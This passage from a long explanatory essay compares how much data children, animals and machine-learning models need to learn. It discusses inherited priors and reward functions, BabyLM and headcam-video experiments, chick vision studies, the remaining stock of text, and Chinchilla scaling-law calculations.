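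The networks trained on photographs started at a higher level, but then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level by itself. What a network inherited also didn't always help with a new task. A network built to recognise digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. When the researchers passed on only the early layers of the photograph network, the compressed version helped with recognising house numbers more than a direct copy of those layers did. This is some support for Zador's idea that the bottleneck favours general rules, but the experiment mainly shows that a learner can inherit a skill without inheriting the ability to learn faster.

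### Inherited rewards

Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher, thinks evolution's main contribution was the brain's loss functions and reward functions, the rules that determine what counts as an error or a success during training, rather than knowledge or a special learning algorithm. He told Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that his "personal hunch" is that AI researchers have neglected these functions. A language model is trained with a very simple one, predicting the next token. The brain may have hundreds or thousands, which apply to different areas and switch on at different ages.

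Marblestone gives a fuller account in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, drawing on a theory by Byrnes. One part of the brain, including the cortex, starts with little useful content and learns throughout life. Another part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed and supplies the training signals. These signals have to reward intermediate steps, because an animal that learned only from whether it survived would die before it learned anything. They also direct attention. Babies look at faces and listen to voices, so more of the data they take in is useful for learning to talk and get along with people.

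It isn't obvious how fixed circuits could reward anything that evolution had never encountered. Marblestone says he would be ashamed if LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly, but the genome can't contain information about LeCun. Byrnes's answer is that the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions. For example, a baby might flinch whenever something small and dark skitters towards it. A second circuit learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex represents at the time, and eventually the word "spider" is enough to trigger the flinch. The genome only has to specify the flinch and the circuit that learns to predict it.

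Patel says in the interview that this would explain how such a small genome could have such a large effect. In a computer program, a reward function can be a single line, and a thousand lines take up hardly any space.

There is little direct evidence. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues sorted about 4.4 million cell nuclei from mouse brains into nearly 5,000 types. They found the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and parts of the hindbrain. Marblestone would expect this, because a circuit that evolution wires for one specific purpose probably needs its own kinds of cell, whereas the cortex can repeat a standard design. But these regions also control breathing, heart rate and many reflexes, and the study didn't test what the extra cell types do. Marblestone himself says the details are not fully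 worked out.

Marblestone agrees with Zador about the colt, since he also assigns reflexes needed at birth to the fixed part of the brain. They differ more about the cortex, and this could matter to engineers. If most of the inheritance is detailed wiring, developers may have to find a substitute through pretraining or a long search like evolution, but if it is a list of rewards, they might be able to write down the important ones.

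### Removing people's assumptions and giving them to a machine

Researchers can make a person's assumptions useless, even though they can't raise a human without an evolutionary history. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with the video game mentioned earlier, in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its underlying structure. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as fast as possible, without telling them the goal.

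| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that have to be climbed in an unusual way | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the version above with textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
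| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were objects, or couldn't rely on similar-looking things behaving similarly, than when they couldn't recognise a key. The researchers raised the pay for the hardest version from $1 to $2.25 because so many people gave up, so even 20 minutes may understate its difficulty.

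Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning program on smaller versions of the game. Hiding what the objects were, or even which things were objects, made no significant difference, as expected for a program that never had those assumptions. It slowed down, to about half its speed, only when the researchers made similar things look different. They attribute this to the network's design, which treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear on the screen.

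Another result from the same study suggests that priors aren't the whole explanation. In a simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program needed about 4 million in both cases. Removing the familiar pictures reduced the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600. Even if people had become eleven times slower, as they did in the larger game when all the cues were hidden, they would still have been over 100 times faster than the program. Some of the remaining advantage must come from assumptions the experiment left intact, such as that things fall down, arrow keys move the character, and a game has a goal. The rest could come from better learning, but the study can't separate the two.

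The experiment also doesn't show which assumptions are inherited, because the players were adults and had learned some of them, such as that keys open doors. According to the paper, the most important assumptions are those that appear earliest in infancy, with a basic notion of objects present by two months. This early appearance suggests that they are inherited but doesn't prove it.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing program that starts with human-like assumptions. It assumes that a game contains kinds of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that some chase or avoid others, and that things happen when objects touch. It then works out which set of rules best explains what it has seen. EMPA learns more by planning ways to bring together objects it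 hasn't yet seen touch, and it uses the inferred rules to simulate possible moves when trying to win.

There are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules for games with only ten kinds of object. If each observation eliminated half of the remaining sets, as in the earlier example with a million rules, about 125 observations would be enough to identify the right set.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured efficiency as the fraction of levels completed times the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the games, and it beat people on about two thirds of them. A standard deep-learning program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player pushes boxes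 into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The deep-learning program took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished the other three.

This is the best evidence that the right prior can produce human-like data efficiency without any mysterious learning algorithm. But the program had a big advantage. Its assumptions were written in a simplified form of the language used to write the games, and it received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image it had to interpret. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the world doesn't fit the program's assumptions so closely. They also found that the assumptions were of little use without a good way of exploring. When EMPA explored largely at random, it failed at many games, about as often as the deep-learning program did.

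### Skills that evolution never prepared anyone for

Patel's main reply to the evolution argument is that, even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining make up for what a child inherits, it doesn't explain why developers still have to buy so much expert data for each further skill. Evolution can't have prepared people for programming languages, yet they learn new ones from much less data, so the human advantage there must come from something more general.

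This objection works well against the idea that people inherit a stock of knowledge and that pretraining replaces it. It is much weaker if people inherit a better way of learning, because predicting text may never give a model anything like the brain's reward signals or its rules for changing synapses, however much text there is. Patel himself thinks evolution probably supplied something like this, and that the equivalent of training the parameters happens during a person's life.

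But anyone who gives Patel this answer can no longer claim that the gap is an artefact. If people need less data for a new skill because they inherited better learning methods through evolution, then models' methods really are worse, as LeCun says. A stronger defence of the artefact view is that text is a poor substitute for inherited knowledge because it leaves out too much about objects and actions, and that models pretrained on richer data will need fewer examples for each new skill.

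Language is a difficult case for both sides. It shows the widest gap in the earlier comparisons, a factor of about 100,000, yet evolution has had little time to improve it. Zador notes that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and that there is no evidence that their brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, most of what helps a child learn to talk is much older than language, and probably includes the ability to pick out objects and agents. In 2019 he inferred that AI should aim for the intelligence of a mouse first, after which language and reasoning might be relatively easy. Machines then acquired language without first reaching a mouse's intelligence, and in a later column he acknowledges that they can write essays and prove theorems. They evidently did not need the older abilities to learn language from trillions of words,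 but a learner limited to 30 million words may still need them.

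## Machines trained on the experience of one child or one animal

The comparisons so far have been between children and machines that had different kinds of experience. Several research groups have tried to remove that difference by training machines on roughly the data a child or an animal receives, then testing for the abilities the child or animal acquires. If the data are the same, any difference in the results must come from the learner.

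Successes are easier to interpret than failures. When a network with random starting parameters acquires an ability from recordings of a child's experience, the ability evidently requires neither a huge corpus nor inherited knowledge of the subject. When a network fails, its learning method may be poor, or it may lack something that children inherit. The recordings may also omit information the child used, since a head-mounted camera doesn't capture the weight of a cup or the child's reason for reaching for it.

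### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, is a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Frank estimates that a child in a talkative family hears a million words a month, which adds up to 10 million in ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years. The organisers supply a corpus of transcribed speech, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, though entrants may build their own.

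In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe the tests. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, the past tense of invented verbs such as "veed", and which objects end up in which box after a series of moves. The organisers also measure whether a model resembles people, for instance whether it assigns low probability to the words where human readers slow down.

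The best models score close to humans on BLiMP. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, chose correctly in 81 percent of pairs after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 percent, and the pooled answers of a group of adults score 96 percent. According to Charpentier and colleagues, some models trained on 100 million words do about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens.

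So the 100,000-fold gap between a child's word count and a model's greatly overstates how much text a model needs to learn basic grammar. These scores are still compatible with Frank's remark that GPT-2 produces nonsense after training on 30 million words. GPT-2 reaches only 75 percent on BLiMP even with 100 million words, and picking the better of two sentences, as BLiMP requires, is much easier than producing a good one.

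GPT-BERT is trained on two exercises. In one it predicts the next word from the words before it, as a chatbot does, and in the other it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The 2025 winners for language tasks refined the second exercise. They hid words more often if the model predicted them poorly, so that it spent less of its training on words it could already predict. In the 10-million-word track, this raised the average score on the language tasks to 58.3, from 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's method, which scored 63.0 to the winner's 58.4.

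The 10-million-word winner also scored only 8.4 on resemblance to people, while a less accurate entry scored 31.5, so a model can evidently get better at a child's tasks without becoming more like a child.

The word limit doesn't count everything that goes into these models, either. A third of GPT-BERT's corpus in 2024 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model trained on far more than 100 million words. In a 2025 track that allowed a teacher model, the winning model wrote endings to stories and a Llama model graded them. But this outside help may not have made much difference. When the organisers retrained GPT-BERT on their own corpus alone, it still beat the other entries in the 100-million-word track, and the models with teachers generally did worse than those without.

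### What the grammar scores leave out

Linguists have long argued about sentences that children rarely hear but still get right. English speakers turn "The girl who is laughing can swim" into a question by moving "can" to the front. A learner who had noticed only that questions begin with the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the girl who laughing can swim?" Children apparently prefer a rule based on sentence structure, and some linguists take this as evidence that children inherit constraints on possible grammars.

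Bazin and colleagues report that small models trained on about 10 million words of transcribed conversations with children failed to follow the structural rule. On a newer set of sentence pairs covering such disputed constructions, GPT-2 got 65 percent right after training on 10 million words, and it barely beat guessing on forming questions. Training on 50 million words, about what a five-year-old has heard, didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite research finding that children process syntax much as adults do by that age.

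Their conclusion is rightly limited. The experiments show only that nobody has yet built a general learner that manages without inherited grammar on this much text, not that a learner needs it. A child also knows who is laughing and who can swim, which a model trained on transcripts has to infer from the words.

Parents use more complex sentences as a child gets older, and many entrants have tried to imitate this by sorting the training text from easy to hard. They ranked it by sentence length, range of vocabulary or grammatical depth, but none of these orders consistently improved scores. Choosing text by its effect on the model's predictions works better, although parents could not make the measurements this requires.

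Speech meant for children doesn't clearly help models either. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP whether researchers trained it on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues infer that models and infants must learn in different ways. That goes a bit far, because BLiMP mostly covers constructions found in any kind of text, and another experiment in their review found an advantage for a child-oriented corpus. Researchers also disagree about how much such speech matters to children, and Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it.

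The competition also limits models to ten passes through their training corpus. The organisers set this limit in 2025 because unlimited repetition favoured teams with more computers, and because a child doesn't hear the same conversation a hundred times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for 2026 covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May as 80.75 percent, which is lower than GPT-BERT scored two years earlier under looser rules.

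### Connecting words with what a child sees

BabyLM's text-only models are trained without images, so they can't connect the word "cup" with what a cup looks like. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, about six days of waking life for a baby awake ten hours a day. The video came from SAYCam, a collection of recordings from three children. They used contrastive learning, which moved the model's representation of each video frame closer to its representation of the words spoken at that moment and further from its representations of words spoken at other times.

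The model learned to connect some words with the right objects. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its representations as rudimentary and says it learned disproportionately from moments when someone named an object in view. So a few days of one child's experience were enough for some word learning without any built-in knowledge of words or objects. A 2025 study by Vong and Brenden Lake examined how robust this kind of learning is.

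Tan and colleagues measured how often those useful moments occur. They took 325 hours of speech from BabyView, a larger collection of recordings by young children, and used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, to score how well each utterance fitted what the camera saw. Only 12.6 percent of utterances fitted well, with some families near 8 percent and others near 16. "There's your green chair" is a typical match, while "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows" describes something the child can't see at the time. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because people could sometimes match a frame with its utterance when CLIP scored the pair low.

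In *EgoBabyVLM* (May 2026), Lin, Rust and colleagues at Meta and several universities tested whether current methods can learn from such data. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView video. One was contrastive, and the other learned to generate the words that went with an image. They also trained both kinds on similar amounts of other material. They then gave each model about 3,700 two-way choices about nouns, adjectives and simple sentences, where guessing would score 50 percent. The words in each model's test all came from its own training data.

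| Training data | Contrastive model (percent) | Generative model (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Children's headcam video (BabyView) | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adults' headcam video | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional videos | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Captioned photographs, 75 percent of captions shuffled | 61.2 | 50.9 |
| Captioned photographs, all captions shuffled | 48.8 | 49.4 |

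Models trained on web-scale data scored between 79 and 93 percent on the same test. Lin and colleagues conclude that today's methods depend on captions that closely match their images, and they have opened a public competition to find methods that don't.

The experiment with shuffled captions helps explain the poor result. With a quarter of its captions still correct, the contrastive model scored 61.2 percent, and with none correct it fell to chance. If about an eighth of what children hear matches what they see, one would expect a score roughly between those two, and the BabyView model scored 53.6 percent. The model seems to struggle with scarce matches in general. Children learn from them anyway, perhaps by following a parent's eyes or pointing finger, or by remembering what somebody mentioned a minute ago.

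But the models' training data differ from a child's experience. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) puts the start of word learning at between six and nine months. At ten waking hours a day, a nine-month-old has had about 2,700 hours of experience, all with the same people and furniture. That is three times the length of the recordings. A nine-month-old would also fail most of the questions about sentences. However, the models received transcripts, so they didn't have to pick out words from a stream of sound. The result is good evidence against these two training methods, but weaker evidence about how far machines lag behind infants.

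Recognising the objects without their names is much easier. Shi and colleagues trained several image and video models on 194 hours of unlabelled video from one SAYCam child. They then used labels to train a simple classifier to identify the type of object from each model's internal representation. The best classifier was correct for 73 percent of images from the same child's recordings, which covered 26 categories, and 81 percent of the time on a separate collection of toys in 12 categories. The results for a standard video model were 59 and 33 percent, so the training method mattered a lot even with the same video.

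There is little sign so far that images help a model learn language, although children seem to learn what many words refer to by looking. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on BabyView did slightly worse on text-only language tests after learning to connect text with images than before. BabyLM's track for text with images received one entry in 2025, which scored below the organisers' own models. LeCun may still be right that language learners need experience of the physical world, but adding images to existing methods hasn't helped.

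### Predicting the next moment

The best results with children's video come from a system that doesn't use words. Aw, Kotar and colleagues, including Frank, trained a network to predict how a scene changes over a fraction of a second (*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, 2026). "Zero-shot" means that the system performs a task without training on examples of it.

The network trains without human labels on pairs of video frames taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. The researchers divide each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second frame's patches, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones.

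Suppose a ball rolls to the left. The first frame shows what the ball looks like, but not where it will go. A few patches of the second frame may show part of the ball in its new position, which is enough to work out the movement but not to draw the whole ball. To fill in the rest of the second frame, the network must take the appearance from the first frame, take the motion from the visible patches, and move everything that belongs to the ball. When the researchers trained the network with patches missing from both frames, it performed much worse.

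After training, the researchers get answers by making a small change to the input and comparing the network's predictions with and without it:

- To follow a point from one frame to the next, they alter the image slightly at that point and see where the alteration turns up in the predicted second frame.
- To judge which of two points is further away, they give the network images from a left and a right camera as if they were successive frames. Nearer things shift more between the two.
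- To find the edges of an object, they take one patch of it and place it slightly to the side in the second frame. The network predicts that the rest of the object will move too, and whatever moves counts as the object.
- To test physical understanding, they show where a hand will be in the second frame and check what the network predicts for the things the hand touches.

The main version learned from 868 hours of BabyView video from 34 children, which is about three months of waking life. It was competitive with systems trained on labelled examples at following points through real video, and it judged relative depth correctly more than 90 percent of the time. At finding objects, it rivalled systems trained on a large labelled collection of photographs but did slightly worse than Meta's SAM 2, which learned from a great deal of human annotation. It scored close to 100 percent on most kinds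 of physical question, such as whether an object moves when a hand pulls away the one beneath it.

Aw and colleagues then trained the network on only 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. That is less than two weeks of waking life, yet the network did about as well as before on most tasks. It also did about as well when it saw each clip only once, in the order they were recorded, apart from some shuffling within periods of up to a day. The complaint about repetition in BabyLM therefore does not apply to this result.

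They compared the network with V-JEPA 2, a video model based on LeCun's ideas that predicts abstract features of a scene instead of pixels. V-JEPA 2 also scored close to 100 percent on most of the physical questions after its usual training on a much larger collection of video, but not after training on the BabyView video. The test can't fully explain the failure, because V-JEPA 2 passed it with more data. The researchers also used each model's internal activity to predict recordings from human and monkey brains. In the higher visual areas, V-JEPA 2's predictions became about 10 percent less accurate when it learned from children's video, compared with only about 2 percent for the new network.

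This comparison doesn't fully support either Musk or LeCun. A better learning method did reduce the need for data, as LeCun would expect, but the method that succeeded predicts pixels, and the one that failed was designed along the lines he favors. This is also a single comparison at one scale, run by the researchers who built the winning model. They say the other models may still have useful representations despite their poor scores, because those models weren't designed to answer questions without further training.

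People also gave the network procedures for moving a patch and comparing the predictions, which a newborn may or may not have. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution might have wired similar procedures into the brain, and that they are short enough to fit in the genome. If so, the experiment builds in a prior about how to use predictions but leaves the machine to learn the predictions themselves, which is much closer to Marblestone's view of inheritance than to Spelke's.

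The physics test is easy in some respects, because the researchers reveal where the hand ends up and count a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the unchanged first frame is. The test covers only what happens within a moment. It doesn't test object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, because the network has no memory beyond two frames. It also doesn't test whether the network expects heavy things to be harder to push. When several outcomes are possible, the prediction tends to be a blurred average of them. No children took these tests, so the claim that the system matches a child's abilities is based on comparisons with other machines.

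### Chicks that have seen one object

With animals, researchers can control everything the learner sees. Justin Wood, of Indiana University, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees. In the second week, Wood showed this object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, so a chick that recognised the object would spend more time near its screen. The chicks did well at all 11 new angles. The task was hard because turning one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other object would.

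A chick that has seen only one object seems to learn from extremely little data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested this in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* by building a virtual copy of the chamber and recording what a chick would see while moving around in it. For each rearing condition, they collected 80,000 images at 10 a second, or a little over two hours of experience. They used the images to train vision transformers, which are image-processing networks of the same general type as language models. These networks have no built-in knowledge of objects or even of which parts of an image are next to each other.

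The transformers learned by treating images less than a third of a second apart as views of the same thing. They then recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. A second kind of transformer, trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a video, matched the chicks too. Convolutional networks, whose design does assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, beat both. Performance rose steadily as the number of images increased from zero to 80,000, and larger transformers didn't need more images than medium-sized ones.

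Pandey and colleagues argue that the chick gets a lot of visual experience. If its brain learns from 10 images a second and it sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in the week. The object is always the same, but the chick sees it from many positions as it walks around and tilts its head. The transformers had far fewer distinct images but went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million viewings. Nobody knows whether to compare the chick's total with the number of distinct images or the number of viewings.

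A more serious problem is that the transformers were tested with the help of labels. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each transformer's output to find out what it had learned, using labelled images of both objects, in the easiest version from 11 of the 12 angles. A chick gets no labels and has never seen the other object before the test. The transformers still performed about as well as the chicks when the labels covered only one angle, which partly answers this objection. When the researchers used no labels, the network beat chance, but that is a lower standard than matching a chick.

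Later work from this line of research supports the same conclusion. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that networks trained on raw, simulated experience came to recognise objects across large changes in appearance, as 35 real chicks had. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with ordinary surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. So whatever chicks inherit for seeing objects doesn't let them learn from every kind of data.

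These experiments weaken one argument for inherited knowledge. Spelke counts the abilities of newly hatched chicks as evidence for core knowledge of objects, but a general learner can acquire at least one of those abilities from a few hours of the right images. The experiments don't prove that chicks acquire it that way, and they don't explain how a colt can walk on its first day.

### Abilities that still take more data

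Machines have learned most from child-sized data when they could check each prediction against what came next. Even 132 hours of video give a network very many predictions to check. That has been enough for networks to learn to follow motion, judge depth, separate objects and, with some help at test time, recognise objects from new angles. Ordinary grammar is similar, because every sentence provides examples of it.

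The models fail on things that appear rarely or only indirectly in their training data, such as the names of objects in everyday video and the structure of unusual questions. On BabyLM's test of everyday knowledge, models score within about ten points of guessing. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a test of conversational rules, such as being relevant and saying neither too much nor too little. Models trained on 100 million words do much worse than children on this test.

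In-context learning may matter most for the wider dispute, since it is the main reason for thinking that large models already learn quickly. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test their models by putting examples in the prompt, but found that the models couldn't learn from them reliably. The organisers cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the parts of a network that detect and continue a repeated pattern form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Ten passes through 100 million words give a model only about 1.3 billion tokens. At a million words a month, a child would need more than 150 years to hear 2.5 billion tokens. Five-year-olds can learn a new game from a few examples, so their ability either has a different source or develops from something other than the quantity of language they hear.

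## How far current training methods can stretch a fixed stock of text

Developers can train models on more language than a child hears, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Sutskever and Musk said around the end of 2024 that AI had already reached that limit.

### How much text is left

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already discounts poor-quality text and allows for training on good text more than once. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, about 13 percent of the estimated stock and among the largest training sets any developer has disclosed. The leading closed companies don't publish their totals. Patel's guess of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens could mean that they have used less than half of the stock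 or all of it.

Musk's claim that AI had exhausted human knowledge by 2024 is therefore hard to defend, though a company could have used up most of the good text available to it. The estimate also covers only public text, which leaves out email, private messages and records like those Musk bought with Cursor.

But developers are heading for a shortage of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3 percent and pretraining compute grows fourfold. If developers divide extra compute evenly between bigger models and more data, they need twice the data each time compute quadruples. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens in 2025 would then reach 320 trillion in 2028, slightly more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total stock of text.

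### What a bigger model can save

Since larger models generally need less data, developers could try to get round the shortage by making models bigger. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, gives an idea of how much this would help. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) and takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

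loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. A and a describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and B and b how it falls as the data grow. Researchers find these five constants by training many models and fitting the curve.

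Training takes an amount of compute roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1 percent bigger has to use about 1 percent less data. The bigger model lowers the loss by about a percent of A/N^a, and the smaller corpus raises it by about b percent of B/D^b. At the best split the two effects cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

So A/N^a equals b/a times B/D^b, and the two terms together equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose the developer gets unlimited parameters for free. A/N^a disappears, and the developer can reduce the data to some smaller amount D′ until the loss is back where it was:

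B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D′/D = (1 + b/a)^(-1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues published a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which makes the fraction 0.117, so the infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the published fit and corrected the constants to about 0.348 and 0.366, which reduces the saving to a factor of 7.1. The saving is small because a well-balanced model's limited size causes only about half of its avoidable loss. Removing that half lets the data term double, which happens when the data shrink about sevenfold.

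In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this calculation to answer people who explain human data efficiency by the size of the brain. They note that the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, a model 20 times larger might match our data efficiency. But by the formula, making a well-balanced model 20 times larger would cut the data it needs by only a factor of 4 to 5. Even an infinitely large model would reduce the requirement from 20 trillion tokens to just under 3 trillion, which is still about 10,000 times what an adult has heard and read. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

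A transformer the size of a brain would have about 100 trillion parameters. If it were trained on an adult's 200 million words, or about 270 million tokens, the formula with corrected constants predicts it would reach the same loss as a model smaller than the smallest GPT-2, with 75 million parameters, trained on 1.9 billion tokens. An adult with this much experience of language can write a contract or run a business, so either the formula breaks down long before this point or it doesn't apply to people.

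### Whether the calculation holds

The derivation assumes that the model starts with the best balance of size and data for its training budget, and many models don't. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than the Chinchilla formula recommends because a small model is cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues describe models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the recommended ratio of about 20. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by that standard.

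If a model has a hundredth of the parameters that would suit its data, most of its avoidable loss comes from being too small. Unlimited parameters would then reduce the data needed by a factor of about 150 with the corrected constants and 300 with the published ones, far more than Patel's factor of 10. The ratio of 75,000 between a 20-trillion-token corpus and an adult's experience would fall to between 250 and 500.

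Such a high ratio can't apply to the model in Patel's example, though. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would need 10,000 trillion tokens, ten times the top of Epoch AI's range for all public text. This ratio makes more sense for smaller models, or for those that use only a small part of their parameters on each token. For a very large model that uses all of its parameters, Patel's factor of 10 is about right if the formula is correct.

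The formula also adds the effects of size and data separately, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models of five sizes repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens. Larger models lost more from having less data. They propose a formula in which size and data interact, and it fits both their results and those of Kim and colleagues better. This probably strengthens Patel's case, since it means that extra parameters help less when data are scarce.

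Extrapolation is a more serious weakness. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, each trained in a single pass over fresh text. A brain-sized model would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest of these. A small change in the exponents has little effect on predictions within the fitted range but a large effect at that size. The formula also predicts loss on text, and nobody has shown that an educated person can guess the next token as well as a frontier model. People may be much worse at this and still learn a new job faster than the model.

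Equating a synapse with a parameter is crude, but it has little effect on the result here. Even if a synapse were equivalent to a thousand parameters, the reduction in data would still be below the limit for an infinite model. The assumption matters more to someone who wants brain size to explain the gap, because under the only formula available for converting size into data, size explains about one of the gap's nearly five orders of magnitude.

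However, the constants describe only one way of training one kind of network. A different training procedure can have a lower limit, and several groups have looked for such a procedure.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a corpus is to train on it for more than one full pass, or epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who trained models with up to 9 billion parameters, found that four epochs were almost as good as one pass over four times as much fresh text. Beyond that, each repetition helped less. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count repetition twice.

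Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a curve in which more passes over the same text always help a little, but Kim and colleagues found that too many make the model worse. Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, which by Patel's estimate is what a person has encountered by the age of 12 or 13. After enough passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to overfit, memorising details of its training text and getting worse at predicting other text. Making the model bigger didn't solve the problem, and with the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

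The remedy was a much stronger dose of a standard technique called weight decay. At each step of training, weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it there, so the peculiarities of a single web page leave less of a trace. Developers usually set the strength to 0.1. Kim and colleagues got the best results from their larger models at 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Bigger models then did better than smaller ones again, and the loss closely followed this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

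loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

At 1.4 billion parameters the second term is only about 0.035, so a larger model would bring almost no improvement. Up to this point the experiment supports Patel, because increasing model size quickly stops helping when the training text is limited to the amount a teenager encounters.

But Kim and colleagues then got the loss below 3.43 without adding any text. They trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the starting parameters and the order of the text, and averaged the models' predictions. An ensemble, as this is called, of three 300-million-parameter models was already better than the predicted limit for a single model of infinite size. With an unlimited number of models, the loss would fall to 3.34, or to 3.27 after they adjusted the training so that each model memorised somewhat more. One explanation, taken from earlier theoretical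 work, is that a passage often contains several useful clues and a single model tends to rely on one of them. Models trained separately rely on different clues, so averaging their predictions uses more of the information in the text.

Ensembling larger models worked best. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it, even with infinite compute. They also trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the improvement while taking less compute to run. The gains carried over to ordinary benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best model trained without heavy weight decay by an average of 9 percent.

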